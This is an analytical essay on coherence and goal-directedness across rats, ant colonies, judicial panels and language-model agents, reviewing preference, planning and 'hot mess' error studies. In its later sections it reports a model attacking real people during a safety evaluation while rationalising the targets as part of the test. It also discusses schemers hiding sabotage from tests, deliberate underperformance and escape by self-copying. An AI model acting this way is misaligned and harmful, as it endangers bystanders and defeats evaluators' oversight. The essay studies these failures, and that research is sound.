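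Predicting a rat's behaviour from its goals can fail after overtraining. The description "it wants the food" stops working for an overtrained rat as soon as the food changes, even though it fits all of the rat's past behaviour and that record is longer than a moderately trained rat's.

### Ants that ignore a decoy

An ant colony's parts are whole animals, each with its own partial information and rules of thumb. *Temnothorax* ants live in rock crevices and hollow acorns, and when something destroys their nest they have to agree on a new one. They prefer dark cavities with narrow entrances.

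Suppose nest A is darker and nest B has the narrower entrance, so neither is clearly better. A third nest, the decoy, resembles B but lets in more light. Adding the decoy changes nothing about A or B, and it is worse than B, so it shouldn't affect the choice between them. But people and other animals often shift towards the option that clearly beats the decoy. Their preferences are then inconsistent, because how they rank A and B depends on whether the decoy is present.

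Ant colonies seem to resist the influence of decoys. Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes how 26 colonies split roughly equally between two nests, and adding decoys had no effect. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, then gave the same kind of choice to isolated ants and to intact colonies. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two nests depending on which decoy they had seen, but the colonies did not.

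The proposed explanation is that the colony compares nests without any ant having to do so:

1. A scout inspects a nest and either accepts it or keeps searching. The better the nest, the more likely she is to accept.
2. If she accepts, she leads a nestmate there.
3. The nestmate inspects the nest and follows the same rule.
4. Once enough ants have gathered in one nest, they start carrying the rest of the colony to it.

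Recruitment quickly turns small differences in individual ants' judgement into a colony's decision. Suppose ten scouts visit a good nest, which ants accept 60% of the time, and ten visit a poor one, which they accept 20% of the time. Six ants accept the good nest and two accept the poor one, a ratio of 3 to 1. If each of these ants brings one nestmate to the nest it accepted, an average of 3.6 newcomers will accept the good nest and 0.4 will accept the poor one, a ratio of 9 to 1.

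A decoy has little influence in this process because most scouts that find it reject it, and a scout that has seen only nest B can't rate B more highly for being better than the decoy. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* notes that a model in which ants accept or reject each nest without comparing it to others reproduces colonies' choices.

Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, used decision times to investigate whether lone ants and colonies compare options or assess them in parallel. If a decision-maker compares options, a second option should slow it down. If it assesses them in parallel and takes whichever first reaches some standard, a second option should speed it up, because the shorter of two assessment times is on average shorter than either one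 alone. Lone ants took longer with two nests than with one, and colonies took less time. The fit wasn't perfect, because colonies that chose the good nest were no faster when they had an alternative. Colonies also didn't choose better than lone ants in these trials, picking the poor nest about 18% of the time, compared with about 16% for lone ants.

Colonies have a clearer advantage over lone ants when there are many nests to inspect. Science News reported that when there were eight nests, half of them good, lone ants chose a good one only 50% of the time. Ants in a colony visited just one or two nests each, and together they chose well. Lone ants do better when the choice is very easy. National Geographic's *Madness of Crowds* reports that they chose correctly 90% of the time, compared with 80% for colonies. Colonies may do worse because recruitment can amplify an early mistake.

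Sharing the work does not guarantee consistency either. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* argues that recruitment that speeds up as more members join can make a group's preferences appear to change when the number of options changes. A consistent colony may still be following a crude rule. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) gave ten colonies a choice between a dark nest with a low ceiling and a narrow entrance and a bright nest with a high ceiling and a wide entrance. The colonies almost always chose the dark nest. They did much the same when the dark nest also had the high ceiling.

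### Three judges and an inconsistent court

A committee can have the opposite problem from the ants, because it can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is legally liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
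|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every judge reasons correctly, but if the court adopts the majority view on each question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that the defendant isn't liable. This inconsistency, called the discursive dilemma, arises because a different pair of judges supports each premise and only Judge 3 accepts both.

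Changing the size of the majority doesn't solve it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that whenever a group must judge two independent propositions, their conjunction and its negation, no procedure can do all of the following:

- accept any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them
- treat all members alike
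- settle every proposition by the same rule, using only the members' views on that proposition
- always produce group judgments that are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.

A group that wants consistent judgments therefore has to give something up. It might try to bring its members' views closer together. If the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other, majority voting produces consistent judgments. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the group adopts that person's consistent views.

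A group might instead let one member or a small board settle conflicts, or it might vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. Under the second method, our court would find the defendant liable, although two of its three judges disagree. List and Pettit describe a more extreme case, in which three workers decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss of pay is bearable. Voting on the premises therefore commits the workers to buying the device, although all three oppose it.

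The problem also builds up over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September a majority may well vote against cutting other spending. Unless the party has some way to make earlier decisions constrain later ones, it can end up with a programme that no member believes in and no government could carry out.

List and Pettit hold that a group must keep its collective judgments consistent if it is to pursue its own purposes rationally. *Collective Wisdom*, which follows their account, suggests that a central bank's monetary policy committee may be at least a "proto-agent" because, unlike a random crowd of pedestrians, it has a procedure for forming collective judgments.

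Critics reply that the procedure is not evidence of a group mind, because members can vote strategically. If Judge 1 knows that the court will vote only on the premises, he can falsely vote that the contract is invalid, creating a majority against it so that the defendant is not held liable. Treating the court as a single reasoner would then suggest that it doubted the contract, even though two of its three judges thought the contract valid. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports that an empirical test of the dilemma found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It concludes that the theory is useful for designing institutions but not for deciding whether groups have minds.

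The critics may be right about minds, but predicting what a group will decide still requires knowing its procedure as well as its members' beliefs. The same three judges with the same opinions will find the defendant liable under one voting rule and not liable under another.

### Why coherence may need its own machinery

The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes a similar point about single agents in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2026). If having goals means showing a certain pattern of behaviour, as it does for Dennett, then any system we credit with goals must be somewhat coherent. A system that constantly undid its own work would not show the pattern, so we would not credit it with the goals.

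A realist holds that goals and beliefs are real states inside the system. On that view, having these states doesn't guarantee that the system is coherent. Sprevak and Fallon write in *Intro to the Symposium* that realists tend to attribute such states piecemeal, so whether a system has one is largely independent of whether it has another. We might find a state that represents getting food and another that represents winning friends, and still not know whether the system can pursue both without undermining either. Shea concludes that realist accounts of agency should also require mechanisms that keep a system's states consistent and prevent its actions from interfering with one another.

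His example is a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep their friends' good opinion. To do reasonably well at both, the person has to weigh them in a fairly stable way. Someone who fills a plate, puts everything back out of embarrassment and then returns for more will end up hungry and embarrassed, even if they plan each trip cleverly.

Shea thinks systems need such mechanisms more as their control of their behaviour becomes more sophisticated, because one action can then defeat the purpose of another in more ways. Simple rules have a similar problem. The mouse's three rules form only three pairs that could conflict, and a conflict in one pair is enough to trap it in a dead end. With 300 rules there are 44,850 pairs, which is too many to check by hand, although most will never be active together.

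He doesn't specify the mechanisms, and they needn't include a central supervisor. In the ant colony, consistency seems to be a by-product of scouts seeing too few nests to compare. In the rat, something has to determine whether habit or expectation controls the next press, and one proposal is that it trades off speed against accuracy. The overtrained rat still presses for food it no longer wants, which suggests that such a mechanism can work well for a long time and then fail when circumstances change.

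## What language-model agents show

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it act. The program describes a situation in words, the model writes out some reasoning and chooses an action, and the program carries out the action and describes the result. This repeats until the task ends.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein use a two-part test for whether language models have beliefs and desires. A model needs internal states that represent the world, and it needs stable dispositions to act, so that its outputs are best explained as promoting goals. Shea's buffet example suggests that a system could have the representations without acting coherently on them.

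Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions for representation from different philosophical theories:

- The internal states carry information about the world.
- They affect what the system does.
- The system reasons with them roughly as people reason with beliefs.
- Their structure mirrors the structure of what they represent.
- A process of selection, such as evolution or training, produced them.

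They argue that language models meet all five. One of their main examples is a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A probe could use the model's internal numbers to classify each square as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They find the evidence about dispositions to act suggestive but inconclusive.

### Finding a way through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines the behaviour and representations of GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model received a whole grid as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

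To test whether the model depended on narrow rules about direction, the researchers reflected or rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't change the length of the shortest route, so a good planner should do equally well. A mouse that follows the left wall might do worse in a mirrored maze, because its route would mirror the one it would have taken by following the right wall in the original, which could be much longer. The model's performance didn't change significantly under any of these transformations.

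In other grids, the agent had to fetch a key to open a locked door that blocked the way, and it succeeded in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. The attraction to the key was fairly weak, because only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal and a random wrong move would often have gone towards the key too. When there were two equally short routes and only one had a useless key, the agent took the key in 67% of runs.

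The researchers suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, a heuristic that helps in most games was competing with the goal in the instructions. In the grids with keys and no second route, assuming that the agent is trying to reach the goal predicts nearly all of its moves. Assuming that it is drawn to keys helps to predict its mistakes, much as assuming caution did for the chess network.

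The researchers also trained a probe to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal numbers. Just before the model began to reason, the probe could identify about 70% to 76% of the squares. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it often missed walls. Of the agent's mistakes, 58% would have been good moves on the reconstructed grid. Many of these mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than weak pursuit of the goal. But the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid, since 87% of the agent's moves were optimal on the real grid and only 82.5% on the reconstructed one.

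Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. Before the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 25% and 0.1%. After the model reasoned, the probe got the first move right 66.5% of the time, but it became less accurate on sequences of five or more moves. The model seems to start with a rough plan and then concentrate on the next few steps.

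This is weaker evidence of planning than researchers have for the Sokoban network. Altering the grid model's numbers changed its moves only when the researchers altered them in every layer at once. The model can also reread the grid and its own reasoning, so it may not need to keep a detailed plan in the numbers that the probes examined.

Experiments on poetry provide better causal evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Internal activity representing "rabbit" and "habit" appeared before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a line that led up to "green". The representation of the planned word affected the words before it, so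 it meets the condition that a representation must influence what the system does, although the plan covered only one line.

### Failing to try and failing to succeed

Maximum entropy goal-directedness can't distinguish an agent that lacks the ability to reach a goal from one that isn't using the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure ability separately and define:

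goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

Suppose two mice each find the cheese 80% of the time in a corridor where guessing would succeed 50% of the time. One has a poor sense of smell and could never do better than 80%, so its score is (80 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 1. The other could find the cheese every time if it fully used its sense of smell, so its score is (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6.

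Everitt and colleagues applied this to language models by having them build towers from simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to choose the two tallest of three, four or five blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error of around 10%. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. The researchers used its errors on that test to simulate the towers it would have built if it had measured equally well in the main task.

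The researchers tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and most built worse towers than their measuring ability allowed. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its ability allowed.

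A low score did not always mean poor performance. One task required the agent to plan two towers and then build them despite random disruptions. No model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet used nearly all their ability. GPT-4o was better at building when tested on that alone, but did no better than the others on the full task, so it scored lower.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four main tasks, and in a similar order when the researchers knocked down a half-built tower to see whether the model would start again. This suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model, though it may not be strength of purpose. Developers often train models to finish promptly and keep their answers short, and a model trained this way might give up some precision to save time. Everitt and colleagues point out that they measured only pursuit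 of the goal in the instructions. The models they tested are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but researchers can still use the method to test newer ones.

### Whether models' preferences fit together

A model's preferences may better indicate whether it has aims of its own. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, in case the order affected the answer.

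They then looked for a utility function that would predict the choices. To allow for inconsistent answers, they gave each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x chosen over y) = Φ[ (μ of x − μ of y) / √(σ² of x + σ² of y) ]

Φ turns the value in brackets into a probability. If the parrot has an average utility of 1, the alternative has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, that value is 1 and the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

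Any behaviour fits some utility function, but this test is harder to pass because each outcome must have the same utility in every comparison. The researchers also checked each model's function against choices they hadn't used to fit it, and the predictions were more accurate for larger models. Circular preferences became rarer with size too, and made up less than 1% of the sampled triples for the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin tosses would produce.

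Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. They concluded that models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions. But the models were only answering questions, and they might act quite differently when carrying out tasks.

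Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this. They first repeated the preference test on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted an average of 94% of new choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low.

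Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges were language models, but they could detect other differences in quality. Work done after adding a direct appeal to do well won 76.8% of comparisons. Offering to fund something harmful made the work worse.

This result is a problem for treating the fitted utilities as the objective of a coherent optimizer. An optimizer with any reason to save effort should work harder for outcomes it values more. But the result doesn't show that the preferences have no influence. A conscientious translator might do equally good work for clients she likes and clients she dislikes, and still choose between them when she has too much work. Developers train assistants to be conscientious in the same way. Zhou and Ackerman also mention earlier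 work in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused.

### Small changes and different settings

The preferences may also be less consistent than they first appeared. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether models respond sensibly when an outcome gets better. Suppose a model prefers a new park to a library, and prefers a park with a lake to one without. If it chooses the library over the park with a lake, its preferences are circular.

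One study used 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model passed a comparison only if it never chose a better version less often than a worse one. The 16 model configurations passed 59.5% of comparisons on average, with scores from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models got 97.3% of direct comparisons between versions right, so they could tell which versions were better.

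This result is partly compatible with the 94% that Zhou and Ackerman found, though the two look very different. A ladder has six steps, and one reversal is enough to fail. If each step had an independent 92% chance of being in the right order, a model would pass only 0.92⁶ = 61% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues also found that models' choices mostly moved in the right direction. A single utility function can therefore predict many of a model's choices well and still be unreliable over a long series of closely related ones.

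Their results also cast doubt on the claim that preferences become more consistent as models get larger. With reasoning turned off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of comparisons, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Turning reasoning on raised these scores to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%, but it didn't help every model. Developers also often train small models to imitate large ones, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate.

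Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between outcomes, either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings (average correlation 0.96). But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another varied by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair.

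Some of the changes concerned outcomes that matter for safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when the setting was a school essay. It did not do so for any region in the news, Reddit and neutral settings. The model's own preferences may have changed with the setting, or it may have been guessing what the user wanted to say in the essay. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate these explanations. In either case, a preference measured in one setting may not predict a model's choice in another.

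Under Goldstein and Levinstein's test, this is fairly good evidence that models have stable dispositions to rank outcomes in broadly the same way. It is much weaker evidence that these rankings work as desires, because desires should affect what an agent does to bring about the outcomes it prefers.

### Tasks that take a person many hours

Long tasks provide stronger evidence of dispositions to act. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so a model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task much faster.

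Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) put the time horizon at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain (5.3 to 66 hours) because METR had few tasks long enough to test it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months in METR's original plot and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

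These figures bear mainly on unity of purpose. Suppose a 12-hour task consists of 12 one-hour steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. To succeed half the time, an agent would need to get each step right about 94% of the time (0.5^(1/12)). An agent that makes more mistakes can still succeed if it notices and repairs them. Either way, its later actions must build on its earlier ones. If it also changes its approach when something fails, it counts as goal-directed.

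An agent can complete long tasks without having consistent preferences about things like parrots and parks. We also can't infer from the length of those tasks whether its failures resemble one another, which depends on how much of its error is bias and how much is variance. Whoever sets the task supplies the goal, so an agent could complete a 12-hour task and have no aim that carries over to the next one.

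The gains are clearest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America also describes tasks that need more judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent with poor judgement can still have a purpose, just as a person can work single-mindedly for a week on a bad idea. But an agent that can't tell whether its work is any good will find it harder to correct its mistakes.

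When people assign a goal, there is a strong case that agents have stable dispositions to pursue it. Agents can finish many hours of skilled work, which would be hard to explain without assuming that their actions promote the result.

### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

An agent can pursue a task effectively and still act against its own stated judgement. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

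Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

This resembles the overtrained rat's lever pressing. In both cases, the information that should have stopped the behaviour was available but didn't stop it. But an attack on a software project takes much more planning than a lever press, so the model was not simply repeating a habit.

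The model may instead have reached a different conclusion while it was working. In the simulations, it often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. Its actions might then have fitted what it concluded at the time, even though it gave a different answer when asked about the same situation separately. The investigation doesn't establish whether that conclusion caused the attacks or was only an excuse for them.

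On either explanation, the model could still have been pursuing the task coherently, but that pursuit was not unified with its judgement about harm. Someone predicting its behaviour from its answers would often have been wrong, and would have done better by assuming that it would do whatever advanced the task.

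## Whether the errors of capable models point in one direction

When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 incident in simulations, the model often attacked again. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein expects the failures of very capable AI to be less consistent than that. His "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. If he is right, a superintelligent machine that didn't do what people wanted would usually fail in a different way each time, and would seldom pursue some other goal steadily.

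### Ranking sixty entities

Sohl-Dickstein first looked for evidence in his 2023 survey. Four participants listed 60 entities, then five people ranked them by intelligence and a different six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell the participants his hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organizations alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

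The coherence question, however, conflated having a simple, fixed goal with not undermining oneself. A commenter on *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the LessWrong version of Sohl-Dickstein's post, imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. A thirsty rat might pull the lever. The tree won't, but it still seems coherent because a short description covers nearly everything it does. Sohl-Dickstein had a similar doubt, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so only because we understand fewer of their actions.

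The way participants chose the organizations may also have created part of the pattern. Suppose organizations are rated from 1 to 10 for intelligence and for coherence, and people have heard only of those whose two ratings total at least 12. A well-known organization with an intelligence of 3 must have a coherence of at least 9, while one with an intelligence of 9 needs only 3. The ratings will therefore tend to move in opposite directions in any list of well-known organizations, even if they are unrelated among organizations in general.

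### Three mice with the same error

Hägele and colleagues, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced these opinions with measurements. Their score is variance divided by total error. Three mice can have the same average squared error of 9 and very different scores:

| Where the mouse stops | Bias | Variance | Total error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 cm past the cheese | 3 | 0 | 9 + 0 = 9 | 0 |
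| 3 cm past it or 3 cm short of it, at random | 0 | 9 | 0 + 9 = 9 | 1 |
| 1 cm past it five times in six, 7 cm past it one time in six | 2 | 5 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 0.56 |

The third mouse never stops short of the cheese, so its errors all point in one direction. More than half of its error still counts as variance, because its errors differ in size.

A rare failure counts almost entirely as variance, even if it is the same failure every time. Suppose a mouse stops exactly at the cheese in nine runs out of ten and 3 cm past it in the tenth. Its average squared error is 0.9. On average it stops 0.3 cm past the cheese, so its squared bias is 0.09, its variance is 0.81 and its score is 0.81/0.9, or 0.9. In general, a system that succeeds in a fraction p of its runs and fails in the same way in all the others has a score of p.

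### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models, which are all now old. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, questions on topics such as being shut down, and 500 programming problems. The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each. For the programming problems, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed. If we apply their formula to a single test, the score is the share of attempts that pass it, as with the mouse that usually succeeds.

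The researchers sorted the questions by how much reasoning a model used on average, and found that the score rose with the amount of reasoning for every frontier model and every kind of task. The plots for the multiple-choice safety questions leave out the sets with no noticeable trend, so the safety questions are weaker evidence than the rest. On one question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt.

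Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the rise. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had a much higher score, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

A critic on LessWrong pointed out that the questions themselves could still explain this. Perhaps short arguments can make only one or two answers look plausible, while long arguments can do so for almost any answer. Suppose short attempts at a question give the right answer 60% of the time and answer B the other 40%. Long attempts also give the right answer 60% of the time, but the rest are split equally among B, C and D. Under one of the paper's formulas, the score rises from 0.60 to 0.73, even though accuracy is unchanged and the model need not have lost track of anything.

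Length by itself doesn't seem to make errors more scattered. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models larger reasoning budgets, accuracy improved, and the score for how scattered their errors were on the science questions fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that the models used the extra reasoning to catch their own mistakes. The link between long reasoning and scattered errors is the paper's most reliable result, but its cause is unsettled.

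### Mixed results on larger models

Model size had less consistent effects. Among the Qwen3 models, which go up to 32 billion parameters, the score fell with size on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. The score on the hardest questions also rose slightly with size for Google's Gemma 3 models, but not for Meta's Llama 3 models. Reasoning length predicted the Qwen3 models' scores better than size did.

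Part of this pattern may come from the formula. One multiple-choice answer can't be 3 cm from another, so the researchers mainly used a version of the score based on probabilities. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), a follow-up about how narrowly fine-tuned models contradict themselves under repeated sampling, includes a reanalysis of this version. When each attempt produces a single letter, as in the experiments on size, its approximations reduce to:

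score = (1 − share of the most common answer) / (1 − share of the right answer)

| Right answer | Wrong answer B | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 60% | 40% | 1 |
| 99% | 1% | 1 |

When a model's most common answer to a question is correct, the numerator and denominator are equal and the score is about 1, however rarely the model is wrong. A larger model is likely to go from mostly wrong to mostly right on many hard questions, which would raise its score on them. On easy questions, much of its remaining error may come from a few that it consistently gets wrong, which would lower its score.

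Hägele and colleagues report similar trends with a formula based on squared differences, which doesn't jump to 1 like this. But if a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, the score from that formula equals the model's success rate, so it can also rise just because the model improves. The jump is less likely to affect the results for Sonnet 4 and the OpenAI models, because the researchers asked those models for a probability for each option.

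### A network that imitates an optimizer

Size had its clearest effect in much smaller networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters. Hägele and colleagues trained them to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves downhill in steps of fixed length to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The networks learned from about 20,000 recorded runs to predict the optimizer's next step. The researchers then let each network take 2,048 steps of its own from each of 4,096 starting points and measured how far from the lowest point it ended up.

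Larger networks ended closer, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, so their scores were higher. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to stay accurate over a long series of steps.

This variance, however, comes from comparing walks with different starting points. Each network always took the step it rated most probable, so it would follow the same path every time from the same starting point. A high score in this experiment could therefore hide a regular failure. Suppose a mouse always stops 3 cm short of the cheese, and starts from the left in half its runs and from the right in the other half. Its average stopping place is exactly at the cheese, so its score is 1, even though it stops short by the same distance in every run.

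*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the small networks' bias is also weak evidence about wrong goals, because it came from a lack of ability. The networks got stuck partway down the bowl, and nothing suggests they were heading anywhere else. That is a fair objection to using the experiment as a model of misaligned AI. But the experiment does show that a network can learn roughly where to go before it can get there reliably, at least when its training data all point to one destination.

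### Averaging several attempts

If a model's errors are scattered, averaging its answers can reduce them. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. The variance was inversely proportional to the size of the group, as theory predicts, and the bias stayed the same.

If we averaged the third mouse's stopping places over five runs, its variance would fall from 5 to 1 and its squared bias would stay at 4. Its total error would therefore drop from 9 to 5, and its score from 0.56 to 0.2. Averaging would not reduce the error of the mouse that always stops 3 cm past the cheese.

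An agent that sends emails or deletes files usually can't make 32 attempts and average them, because it can't undo the first. Where averaging is possible, the same model can make scattered errors on single attempts but very consistent errors once its attempts are averaged. We therefore have to decide whether "the system" is the model making one attempt or the model averaging many before we can describe its errors.

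### The dispute over the conclusions

The critique accepts that scattered errors increase with task length. It mainly objects that the researchers drew conclusions about superintelligent AI that their results couldn't support. It also accuses them of emphasizing model size selectively, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that two of the paper's three main comparisons show a clear link between greater intelligence and more scattered errors. But those two are his survey and the networks that imitate an optimizer. Only the third uses language models, and its results are mixed, so for language models the critique is more convincing than his reply.

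Hägele and colleagues changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in much of the paper, and in their revised blog post they call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the original post, calling parts of it sloppy, and explained that the error-incoherence score is separate from how often a model fails and from how consistent its successful attempts are. So the score doesn't conflict with the growth in time horizons, because a model can fail less often on long tasks while variance makes up more of its remaining error.

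A model with almost no error can still get a very high score. The critique gives an example with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which produces a score of almost exactly 1. Its author asks why that should reassure anyone who fears that the model will pursue a harmful goal. Sohl-Dickstein thinks it should be somewhat reassuring, because any unintended goal would probably vary between copies of the model and over time. This reply assumes that the remaining error is related to goals. If the error consists of occasional arithmetic slips, the score shows only that the slips vary, not what the model would do with an opportunity to seize power.

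They also disagree about schemers. Sohl-Dickstein says that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome its developers don't want, so its failures would show up as bias. This is true if the tests include situations where it stops pretending. If it keeps pretending throughout the tests, its scheming adds no error, and its score depends entirely on its honest mistakes. If it sabotaged one attempt in a hundred at the same task, always in the same way, its score would be 0.99.

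The paper also makes a more theoretical argument that, among all possible systems whose states change over time, those that optimize one fixed objective are extremely rare, so we shouldn't expect to get one without a lot of effort. The critique replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training still produces them. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said that developers have to work hard for every useful property. He added that AI companies are trying to reduce total error and don't care how it divides into bias and variance. He is probably right about their intentions, but reducing total error could still change that division as a side effect.

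### One wrong goal and two doors

The revised paper still concludes that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks probably won't reflect the pursuit of any stable goal. Whether a high score supports that conclusion depends on what the researchers measured.

Suppose an experimenter wants a mouse to go through the middle of three doors in a wall and stop at a bowl of water on the other side. The mouse wants some cheese 3 metres beyond the bowl. It always uses one of the two side doors, each 3 metres from the middle one, and chooses between them at random because both routes are equally quick.

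- If we record which door it uses, its errors are 3 metres to the left or right at random. The bias is 0, the variance is 9 and the score is 1.
- If we record how far past the bowl it stops, the error is always 3 metres. The bias is 3, the variance is 0 and the score is 0.

The mouse, the runs and the unwanted goal are the same in both cases. Someone who saw only the first score might conclude that the mouse had no particular goal.

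A low score isn't good evidence of a wrong goal either. A student who has memorized a hundred unrelated false facts will give the same wrong answers in every exam and score 0. This is because the formula compares attempts at the same question and doesn't measure whether errors on different questions have anything in common. To find out whether a model's errors serve one goal, we would have to propose a goal and check whether failures on different tasks bring it about.

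Scattered outcomes can still be evidence against some goals. One commenter on the critique argued that a very capable system with a wrong objective would usually know the best way to achieve it, so it would have no reason to act randomly unless several actions were equally good. If a model had many chances to copy itself to another computer but did so only occasionally, with no pattern to the timing, that would be evidence against a steady aim of escaping. But answering a multiple-choice science question does not help a model escape, so scattered answers provide very little evidence about whether it has that aim.

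Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured outcomes and means separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They define outcome consistency for a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Trajectory consistency measures how similar an agent's actions, and their order, are across runs. An agent that always reaches the same result by different routes has high outcome consistency and low trajectory consistency, as we would expect from the mouse with two doors.

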